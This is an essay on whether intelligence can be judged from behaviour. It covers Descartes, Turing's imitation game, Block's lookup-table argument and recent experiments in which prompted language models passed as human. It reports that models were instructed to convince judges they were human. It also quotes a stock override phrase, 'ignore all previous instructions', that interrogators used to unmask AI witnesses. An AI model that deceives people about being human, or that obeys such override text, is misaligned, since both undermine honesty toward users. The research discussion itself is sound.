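# Recognising intelligence by its effects when no single test is decisive

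## What it means to judge intelligence by its effects

People judge one another's intelligence by its effects, the things a person observably does or brings about, such as answers, actions, solved problems and completed work. People who have heard a colleague explain things and watched her get out of difficulties call her intelligent without inspecting her brain, and they would think it odd to ask for more evidence. The question of whether effects can support the same judgement about a machine is older than the computer, and it has become practical now that people talk to machines every day.

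Universities already judge understanding by its effects in the viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) imagined such an examination on a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the candidate answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day too, the candidate explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. The answers are impressive because each one fits a question the candidate could hardly have prepared for, and the examiner can see this without learning anything about the candidate's brain.

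### From behaviour to mind

Inferring a mind from such behaviour raises the problem of other minds, which is how anyone can know, or justify believing, that other beings have thoughts and feelings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Other Minds*, Anita Avramides gives analogy and inference to the best explanation as the standard replies, and testimony as a more recent one.

The argument from analogy goes back to John Stuart Mill. You are a human being like me, you behave and use language much as I do, and I have a mind, so you probably have one too. The usual objection is that this generalises from a single case. Philosophy Talk, a radio programme and website, compares it to a driver seeing a box of tissues on the front seat of one of two hundred similar cars on a freeway. The driver has very little reason to expect tissues in the rest.

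Inference to the best explanation means accepting the hypothesis that explains the observations better than its rivals do. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry described it as arguably the most common view among philosophers who have worked on the problem of other minds. On this view, mental states cause people's behaviour, and we believe in other people's mental states because nothing else explains their behaviour so well. In *Our Knowledge of Other Minds*, McGinn compares mental states, understood this way, to atoms and fields of force, which physicists also posit to explain what they observe. He contrasts this with the view that we simply see that someone is in pain, as we see a tree.

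The choice between the two arguments matters a lot for machines. The argument from analogy weakens as the other being's body and history grow less like ours, and a computer shares neither with us. Inference to the best explanation does not require this likeness, but it does require a comparison with rival explanations. These are rarely serious when we judge other people, but they may be when we judge a machine, since someone could have stored the answers in advance or could be typing them in the next room.

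### Descartes' two marks of reason

The French philosopher René Descartes put the problem in terms of machines three centuries before Turing. Looking at passers-by in the street, he asked whether he saw more than "hats and coats which could conceal automatic machines" (quoted in Avramides, 2023, *Notes to Other Minds*). In *Discourse on the method* (1637), he had already explained how to find out. He granted that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape from a real ape, but he thought a machine in human form could always be told from a real person in two ways.

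One of Descartes' tests was language. He could easily conceive of a machine that utters words, even words that suit what happens to its body, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and crying out that it is hurt when touched in another. He could not conceive of a machine that varies its words to reply fittingly to whatever people say in its presence, which even the dullest human being can do. Magpies and parrots lack this ability, although they can pronounce words. People born deaf and mute show it by inventing signs to make their thoughts known, so the mark of reason is the flexible use of signs, whether or not they are spoken.

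Descartes's other test was whether a machine could act suitably in any situation. A machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it did not act from knowledge. Descartes called reason "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion". A mechanism, by contrast, needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, and he thought no machine could contain enough arrangements for all the occurrences of life. For the same reason, he did not accept that animals have minds just because they outdo us at one thing, much as nobody thinks a clock has reason because it keeps time more exactly than any person.

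Both marks concern range, not peak performance. Descartes used them to infer a lack of reason from failure. Inferring reason from success requires his further premise that nothing without reason could succeed. He offered no proof of that premise. He said it was "morally impossible" for a machine to have as many arrangements as success would require, which at the time meant impossible for all practical purposes.

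Chatbots use language far better than Descartes expected any machine could. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) judge that most chatbots have linguistic competence mostly equivalent to that of humans, though they leave it unclear how much the chatbots understand. Either these programs have something of what Descartes called reason, or a mechanism without reason can do far more with words than he supposed. Both hypotheses predict fluent conversation, so fluent conversation alone cannot show which is right.

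### Turing's convention and the observer's part

Turing took up the problem of other minds in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson had refused to accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this means the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that a person thinks is to be that person. Each person will then believe that they think and others do not. Turing allowed that this solipsism "may be the most logical view to hold", but said that in practice people avoid the quarrel by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most of those who shared Jefferson's doubts to give them up rather than become solipsists, and then to accept his own test, in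 which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation.

This appeal to consistency has some force, because anyone who accepts a stranger's conversation as enough needs a reason to reject the same conversation from a machine. One such reason is that the stranger has a human body and had a human childhood, so we never rely on the conversation alone. One can reject solipsism and still find that the machine's case lacks this support. Wolfe Mays, a colleague of Turing's at Manchester, made a related point in *Can Machines Think* (1952). He wrote that if an artefact showed every sign of intelligent behaviour but looked very unlike a man, we would hesitate to say that it was capable of psychological experiences.

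In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the properties of the thing. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people may therefore disagree about the same object because one has found out its rules. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, recounts the small experiment that accompanied this remark. Turing had a person play chess by following written rules, as a computer would, against an opponent who did not know whether he faced these rules or an ordinary weak player. Turing reported that playing against such a "paper machine" gave a definite feeling of "pitting one's wits against something alive". In a 1952 radio discussion, he added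 that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

Proudfoot concludes that Turing understood intelligence as a response-dependent concept, as colour is on some accounts. On this view, a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, and a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted version of the game. The 1948 remark doesn't quite establish that conclusion, because it concerns what we *regard* as intelligent, and an observer who doesn't know the rules may simply be mistaken. Knowing the rules also doesn't always give us a reason to stop calling something intelligent. If neuroscientists could predict every step of a mathematician's proof, few people would conclude that she wasn't intelligent. Even on the more cautious reading,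 an impression of intelligence depends partly on the observer, so we need to know who had it and what that person knew about the system.

### Three questions that people run together

We can ask three separate questions about intelligence: what it is, what would show that something has it, and when people may properly use the word. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes the first two and treats changes in how people use words as a further matter.

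Rival interpretations of Turing's test show how easily a claim about what intelligence is blurs into a claim about what would show it. Ned Block, a philosopher of mind, took the test to define intelligence as the disposition to give sensible verbal responses to whatever one hears. James Moor took it as a source of evidence, holding that passing a rigorous test would give "good inductive grounds" for attributing thinking to a machine. Proudfoot rejects both as readings of Turing. She objects to Block's reading because the game measures the interrogator's reaction and not the machine's behaviour directly. Against Moor's, she cites Turing's agreement, in the 1952 discussion, that judges may not go behind the scenes to criticise the machine's method. This second objection concerns what Turing intended and does not refute Moor's own claim, since behaviour can be evidence of an inner process that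 the judge never sees.

Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport separates the prediction into a claim about ordinary use of words and a claim about educated opinion. He argues that ordinary use has changed because people now talk to large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations) and rely on their answers. Educated opinion has not settled that these programs are intelligent. People can apply a word to new things without establishing what those things are like. "Computer" once meant a person who calculates, and nobody thinks a smartphone is intelligent because of its name. Rapaport thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a program to be intelligent. That is plausible if the concern is how far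 people will trust what the program tells them, but much less plausible if the concern is how it will cope with an unfamiliar task, since the popularity of a word doesn't help predict that.

### Criterion and evidence

A criterion of intelligence is a condition that, if met, is enough to establish that a system is intelligent. Evidence makes intelligence more or less probable without settling the question. Suppose a man wants to know whether his sister won a chess game. If he sees her opponent's king in checkmate, he knows she won, because checkmate is a criterion of winning. If he sees her leave the hall smiling, he has evidence, because she is more likely to smile after a win, but she might also be pleased with a draw against a stronger player. A scowling opponent and a congratulatory handshake from her coach would make him surer, and he could end up with no serious doubt without ever seeing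 the board.

Turing called his test a "criterion" for thinking, and he meant that passing it was sufficient but not necessary. He conceded that a machine might think in a way very different from a person, and that such a machine could fail. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble us if some machine passes. Moor holds that even passing is only evidence of thinking, though possibly strong evidence.

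### Intelligence, general intelligence and AGI

What counts as evidence of intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined, and researchers have proposed many definitions. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, quoted in *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025), defined it as a measure of how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments. The AI researcher François Chollet emphasises how efficiently an agent acquires new skills. A program that plays a hundred games well after millions of practice rounds in each does well by Legg and Hutter's definition, at least across those games, but by Chollet's it may do worse than a child who picks up one unfamiliar game in an afternoon.

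Ng objects to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence because some systems, such as image generators, have no clear goal or environment. He instead defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce further examples of it. Intelligence is therefore specific to a concept, and he accepts that pigeons are intelligent at classifying breast-cancer tissue slides, which they can do with up to 95% accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training. He also accepts that a system relying heavily on memorised answers can qualify, which a definition centred on learning new skills would deny. What people are willing to infer from an ability can also depend on its origin. Pothos and Widdows would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home over more than 100 kilometres, because nearly all pigeons have that skill through evolution.

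None of these definitions implies consciousness, because they concern what a system can do or learn, not whether it feels anything. Ng gives the example of a simple program that solves calculus problems better than most people, though few would attribute any experience to it.

Narrow intelligence is ability at one task or a few related ones, like that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. General intelligence means enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability across many kinds of task, with humans as the standard example. Psychologists also use the phrase more specifically, for the general factor that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 to explain differences in people's test scores. Louis Thurstone argued in 1938 for seven primary abilities instead. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*,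 the psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and says, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, some of which conflict, as when young children learn flexibly but plan badly. This is a reason to doubt that a single power can do everything, but a being could still have breadth by having many separate abilities.

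The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) became popular around the turn of the century among researchers who thought their field had retreated into single tasks such as chess. Definitions differ on the level of ability required. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", with separate grades for narrow and general systems. They chose to judge systems by what they could do, regardless of how they did it. They rated several chatbots of the time as emerging AGI, meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They did not specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must master to count as general.

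## Why passing one test does not settle the question

Turing based his proposed test for thinking on a parlour game. In the imitation game, as he described it in 1950, an interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman and knows them only as X and Y. The interrogator questions them by teleprinter, so that their voices don't reveal who is who, and then must say which is the man. The man tries to cause a mistake. If asked about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, but saying that she is the woman doesn't help because the man can say the same. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In what most people now call the Turing test, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator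 that they are human.

Turing's sample questions cover poetry, chess and arithmetic. When the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the witness declines and says "I never could write poetry". The witness solves a chess problem correctly after fifteen seconds, giving checkmate with the rook. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the witness takes about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing did not remark on the error, but it suits the game, because a witness who adds instantly and perfectly is probably a machine.

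Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This is a fairly low bar. Random guessing would be right half the time, so machines could meet it even if interrogators still did better than chance. Turing offered the figure as a prediction and did not call it a pass mark. Experimenters today usually look for 50%, where interrogators can no longer tell the machine from the human.

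### Criterion or evidence

A criterion is attractive because it ends arguments. *Turing’s Brainchild* compares Turing's test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns "delicate and unreliable judgments" about whether the ball went in "into indisputable results".

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block objects to the view that being intelligent simply means passing a particular test, because it stipulates that a measuring instrument is infallible. On that view, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether a machine that failed did so for some unrelated reason. We ask such questions about every other instrument. A thermometer in direct sunlight, for example, may give the wrong air temperature. Turing didn't claim to be offering a definition. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes his 1952 broadcast, in which he said that if he had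 to define thinking he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". But even his more modest claim, that passing is sufficient for intelligence, requires that nothing unintelligent ever passes.

James Moor's *An analysis of the turing test* (1976) treats a pass as inductive evidence, which can justify a conclusion that later evidence overturns. Of the sources used here, Kaas's *Transcendence* (2023) discusses his argument most fully. Moor noted that "our knowledge of thinking by others has an inductive basis", and thought it odd to hold machines to a higher standard. He accepted that what we find inside a machine might overturn our verdict, but rejected the claim that we must look inside before reaching one. If we open up a machine that talks well and find only stored replies, we may change our minds, but our first verdict was still reasonable on the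 evidence we had.

Moor argued that evidence from outside the conversation might overturn the verdict of a Turing test, but that we don't need it before reaching one. He called the complaint that the Turing test is only one test "a misleading numbers game", because a conversation can examine so many activities. Kaas disagrees in part about how much other evidence a conversation can replace. He accepts that a pass supports the inference that a machine has a certain kind of intelligence, but he would want evidence from elsewhere before inferring that it thinks like a human.

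### Dennett's quick probe

In his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test as a quick probe, a small sample of behaviour from which one infers a much wider ability. According to *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a summary posted to an AI mailing list, Dennett felt that people had misunderstood and misused Turing's idea.

Dennett explained the argument by comparing it to a test for great cities. Suppose you call a city great if, on any given day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular elaborate French fish dish. You check for the fish mainly because a city that offers all four things almost certainly offers thousands of others, which would take longer to check. But a small town could pass if its council hired some musicians, athletes and a cook and borrowed a Rembrandt. The test is reliable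 only as long as nothing much less than a great city can pass it and nobody has set out to pass it by supplying just the things it checks.

Applied to conversation, the argument has two premises. The first is that nothing with only narrow abilities could answer whatever an interrogator might ask. The second is that interrogators actually ask such a wide range of questions.

Chess shows how the premise about narrow abilities can fail. Playing chess well was long a reasonable quick test of intelligence in people, who learn the game with abilities they also use for other things, but it showed very little about Deep Blue, which IBM built to play chess. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second and scoring them with rules its engineers had tuned for chess. It couldn't have played draughts or explained chess to a child. Later machines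 have been somewhat broader. Kaas points to AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi. He thinks it plays them intelligently, though it cannot hold a conversation.

A conversation test is much harder to pass with a narrow ability, since the interrogator can move from chess to poetry to a quarrel with a neighbour. Philosophers have imagined a lookup table that could pass without intelligence by storing a reply to every possible conversation, but nobody could build one. In practice, the bigger problem is that organisers can restrict the range of questions. The first contest for the Loebner Prize, held in 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston, was advertised as the first real Turing test. According to an account on the personal website Gigamonkeys, no program of the time had any chance in an open conversation, so the organisers limited each program, and each human, to a single topic, such as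 Burgundy wines or Shakespeare's plays. Ten judges were to spend fourteen minutes at each terminal. A program that knows only about Burgundy could do well in such a contest, so the contest is useless as a quick probe of intelligence. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, argued that the design prevented any useful outcome.

Judges can restrict a test, just as organisers can. A judge who is free to ask about anything restricts the test by choosing to ask how the witness's day is going.

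### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, began with a simpler test in which an interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that GPT-4, with the best of their prompts, was judged human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), GPT-4 was judged human in 54% of games and people in 67%. Because an interrogator in this kind of test can go wrong by assuming that most witnesses are human, Jones and Bergen moved to Turing's three-party form, in which exactly one of two witnesses is a person. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators had identified older language models as the machine more than 90% of the time.

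Jones and Bergen reported the new experiment in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and then, with a longer replication, in a journal article, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as an interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator chatted with two witnesses at the same time on a split screen that looked like a messaging app. A short delay, which grew with the length of the messages, kept the machines from replying suspiciously fast. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which witness was human and gave a reason. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

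The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators could spot a weak machine. A basic prompt told all the language models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also gave them recent news and details that the participants would know, such as the pay. In some games, further instructions told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after testing five prompts and seven models.

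The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
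| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators comparing it with a real person judged it to be the human 73% of the time, well above chance in both groups. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does.

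Whether the models passed without the persona depends on the pass threshold. Overall, interrogators chose them as the human in more than 30% of games, enough to meet Turing's forecast, but the undergraduates did so in fewer than 30%. Neither model reliably reached 50%.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran the test again with 205 new participants from Prolific, who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. In 396 games, each with nearly three times as many messages as before, interrogators still could not pick out the person when the machine was GPT-5 or LLaMa. But GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant, so the longer test is much stronger evidence that such models are hard to detect than that they seem more human than people.

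The effect of the persona is harder to interpret. It doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%, although the model knew and could work out the same things with either prompt. Most of the improvement must have come from its manner. Jones and Bergen reply that every machine needs instructions of some kind, and that a trick might save a machine from an obvious mistake but could not make it seem more human than half of the real people it plays against. They are partly right, because following a description of a character through an unpredictable conversation takes some ability, which ELIZA lacks. But the score doesn't measure how much ability it takes, since it doubled while the model's ability stayed the same.

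Kaas sees a more general danger, known as Goodhart's law, which says roughly that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He imagines measuring a bedroom's tidiness by the amount of clothing on the floor, then gluing the clothes to the walls and ceiling. Jones and Bergen had good reason to look for the most effective prompt, since they wanted to know whether any current system could pass. Such a search still resembles the small town's hunt for musicians and a painting, and a pass that follows it is weaker evidence of everything else the test was meant to sample.

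### Friendly conversation and aggressive probing

The result persuaded few experts that the models were intelligent. Rapaport explains the gap between expert and popular opinion with two terms from Dennett, "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In a friendly conversation, an ordinary person chats with the machine and either can't tell it from a human or isn't trying to. In aggressive probing, an expert sets out to find what the machine lacks. The friendly judge compares the machine with ordinary people, while the expert compares it with an ideally intelligent person who can plan, remember, revise beliefs and explain the real reasons for an answer. Rapaport thinks that language models have passed with friendly judges but not with experts, though he allows that they may already have some of the abilities he lists.

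Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, the subject of most of Turing's own examples, in only 12%. Their reasons for choosing a witness followed a similar pattern. The most common was linguistic style, at 27%, and some interrogators chose a witness because it had made a typing error. Dennett's premise about the range of questions therefore failed in most of these games, even though the rules allowed any question. Eight messages of small talk also fall short of the *rigorous* test that Moor had written would give good evidence of intelligence.

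More time doesn't help much if the judge doesn't know how to use it. In the fifteen-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) found something similar with AI models as judges. When Google's Gemini imitated Anthropic's Claude Opus, Claude detected it 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. Gemini's imitation fooled Ministral, a weaker judge, nearly every time, no matter how many turns Ministral had.

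Even an expert might not have recognised GPT-4.5 as a machine. In their 2023 study, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models were better at detecting them, but in the later experiments this knowledge made no consistent difference. They did not recruit specialists in AI or psychology, but suggest doing so next. The most successful interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all its previous instructions. These aggressive methods mainly reveal that the witness is a machine. A visitor from another planet might also react strangely to nonsense, but we wouldn't conclude that the visitor was stupid. To find out whether a machine is intelligent, an expert has to ask questions that are difficult for any witness, human or not, and judge how good the answers are.

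Turing asked only for an average interrogator, and in 1952 he added that the jury should not be expert about machines. Experts who remain unconvinced therefore doubt that a pass under his rules shows very much, rather than claiming that GPT-4.5 broke them. Jones and Bergen largely agree. They suggest the test now measures how humanlike a machine seems, and write that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. In UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would, which is not the "math and logic problem-solving intelligence" he thinks Turing had in mind.

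Some people go further and dismiss Turing's idea altogether. SelfAwarePatterns' *Why I still think Turing’s insight matters* (2025), a blog post about an article in *Nature*, criticises many of the people quoted in the article for doing this, arguing that Turing had replaced a hopelessly vague question with a testable one. Moor's reading is compatible with this reply. The experiment is good evidence that a machine can keep up a humanlike conversation with strangers for fifteen minutes, which no machine could do a few years earlier. It is much weaker evidence about abilities that few of the strangers asked about.

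### Why failing is inconclusive too

People also fail the Turing test. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators mistook a real person for a machine about a third of the time. In the three-party games, they chose the human witness over GPT-4.5 with its persona only 27% of the time. Nobody concludes that these people could not think. They failed because they were dull or terse, or because they didn't match their interrogator's idea of how a human sounds.

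Turing conceded that a thinking machine might fail his imitation game, and illustrated this by reversing the roles. If a man had to pretend to be a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but it would not show that he lacked intelligence. An honest machine would fail the usual version just as quickly, because it would admit to being a machine when asked.

Anyone who ranked ELIZA, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 by this test alone would get their abilities badly wrong. Without the persona, neither GPT model did significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although both can write essays and solve problems that ELIZA's few pages of 1960s rules cannot. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

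A machine can also fail because of the form of the test. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for spoken conversation, the best machine score was 37.8% in English and 36.6% in Chinese, while human speakers scored 86.7% and 70.0%. An unnatural voice may be enough to give a machine away, even if its words are sensible. Turing used a teleprinter to keep voices out of his test.

Raising the pass mark makes an unintelligent program less likely to pass, but it also makes an intelligent person more likely to fail. With the Prolific participants, ELIZA came within three percentage points of Turing's 30% mark. If the mark were 67%, the average for people in the 2024 experiment, some of those people would presumably have failed. Both errors are possible because an ability narrower than intelligence may be enough to pass a single test, and a participant may fail it for reasons other than a lack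 of intelligence.

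## Whether an unintelligent process could produce the same behaviour

In 1981, Ned Block worked out in detail how a lookup table could pass a conversation test without any intelligence. Philosophers call his machine Blockhead, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often present it as a decisive objection to Turing's test. Some real processes also look much cleverer than they are, and experimenters have been learning to expose them for more than a century.

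### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues against the most careful version he could construct of the view that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. This version defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The capacity doesn't depend on a gullible judge or a lucky conversation, and people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still have it.

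1. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast, so there are only finitely many conversations that could take place by typing in an hour.
2. A very large and clever team could, in principle, list all of these conversations in which one party's replies are sensible.
3. A simple machine could use the list to talk. The judge types sentence A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.
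4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything the judge might type, but it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

To keep the replies consistent, Block suggests that the programmers write down what his imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. If the machine makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent. Unlike someone answering by radio, who has to hear the question first, the programmers finished their thinking before the test began.

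There are two objections to the premise that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster. The first is that, by the same reasoning, any computer's intelligence would belong to its programmers. Block answers that programmers could build a machine that learns and solves problems, and that its puns would be its own because nobody had written them in advance. The second is that judging a system by its internal workings is prejudiced. Block replies that if Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, we would still call them intelligent even if psychologists found that their minds worked on quite different principles from ours. He therefore excludes one kind of process without requiring the human kind. He says that the lookup table lacks "richness" of information processing, but admits that he can't say much more about what that richness is.

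Block also argues that we already consider how people produce their behaviour when we judge them. In his example, Jones, a beginner at chess, plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so they are playing each other. Jones will either draw both games or win one and lose one, which is an astonishing result for a beginner. Once we know his method, we stop taking the result as a sign of skill, without changing what we mean by "skill".

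Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows this. The team wrote its list before today's news, so questions about current events might expose the machine. Block thinks the team could avoid this by having the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. If the judge told this Crusoe the news, the list would already contain a sensible reaction. If the list really is complete, it is hard to see what the judge could say to expose the machine.

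### How large the table would have to be

Five hundred characters is about a hundred words, or half a minute of speech. If the judge may use only the 26 letters and a space, there are 27⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁷¹⁶, strings of that length. Nearly all of them are gibberish, which the programmers might leave out. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so for someone who has read the text so far, the next letter is on average about as uncertain as a coin toss. That leaves about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, plausible strings. The observable universe contains some 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10⁷⁰ strings.

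Block had made a similar calculation. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, guessed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He replied that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, even if it isn't feasible. The view he was attacking is about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it.

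Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, grants this point. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he then asks what we may conclude when a machine passes a test in our actual universe, and he answers in two steps.

The first step is to infer a general capacity from a sample of conversations. If 75 out of 100 darts thrown at random at a board hit red, the board is very probably more than half red. The same reasoning applies to a machine that replies sensibly in at least 75% of a random sample of conversations. If it could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing so well would be about 1 in 500 with a sample of 100, and about 1 in 10²⁷ with a sample of 1,000. A memorising machine that does this well must therefore have stored replies for about half of everything that anyone might have said, not just for the conversations in the sample.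 The calculation assumes that judges draw at random from the whole range of possible conversations. Judges who mostly make small talk, as they did in Jones and Bergen's experiments, sample only a small part of that range.

The second step sets a limit on storage. As a deliberately generous estimate, Shieber supposes that every region of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across could store one bit. The universe could then hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table that large could cover only about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. The table for 500 characters would just fit, but it would exceed the limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits that physicists derive from the surface area of a region of space, as well as another estimate of 10⁹⁰. Because the table grows exponentially, mistakes about the physics make little difference. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table could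 cover only about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

A table that filled the universe would also be useless in conversation, because its replies would take billions of years to arrive. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) accounts for signal travel time, which reduces the longest test that a memorising machine could pass from about 37 seconds to about 27. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

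Shieber's calculation works against Block's table only if the table is complete, and he claims no more than that. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) requires anyone who argues from such a program to assume a complete table rather than appeal to "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". But Block had also suggested a more practical machine. Most people get bored, misread questions and wander off the subject, so a machine that only had to do as well as they do might manage with a modest number of stored conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. Physics rules out the complete table but not this machine, so something that passes a five-minute test might still be much shallower than a mind.

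### What a machine's origin tells us

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that the behaviour of current AI systems shows general intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a large enough lookup table could do any task that involves typing, though nobody would call it intelligent. He regards the table's size as "beside the point", since once we accept that an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, how large or complicated it has to be is an open question. He adds that large language models have now shown that such a system can be much smaller than the universe.

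Maudlin is right that Shieber's calculation doesn't refute the conceptual point, as Shieber says. Maudlin's remark about language models is weaker because it assumes that they are unintelligent, which Chen's group disputes. Although the lookup table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, it doesn't show that a particular machine that gives good answers lacks it, just as the possibility of a perfect forgery doesn't show that a particular painting is forged.

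Maudlin also argues that how well behaviour serves as evidence of intelligence depends on what we know about its source. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If they learnt that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, and that the shop might be selling some of it, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, when we judge a person's answers, we rely on knowing that they come from a human brain and not from a phone under the table. We know that a large team of engineers built the chatbot, and Maudlin thinks it would be a mistake to ignore this. He would more readily attribute intelligence to an alien made of silicon, since it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

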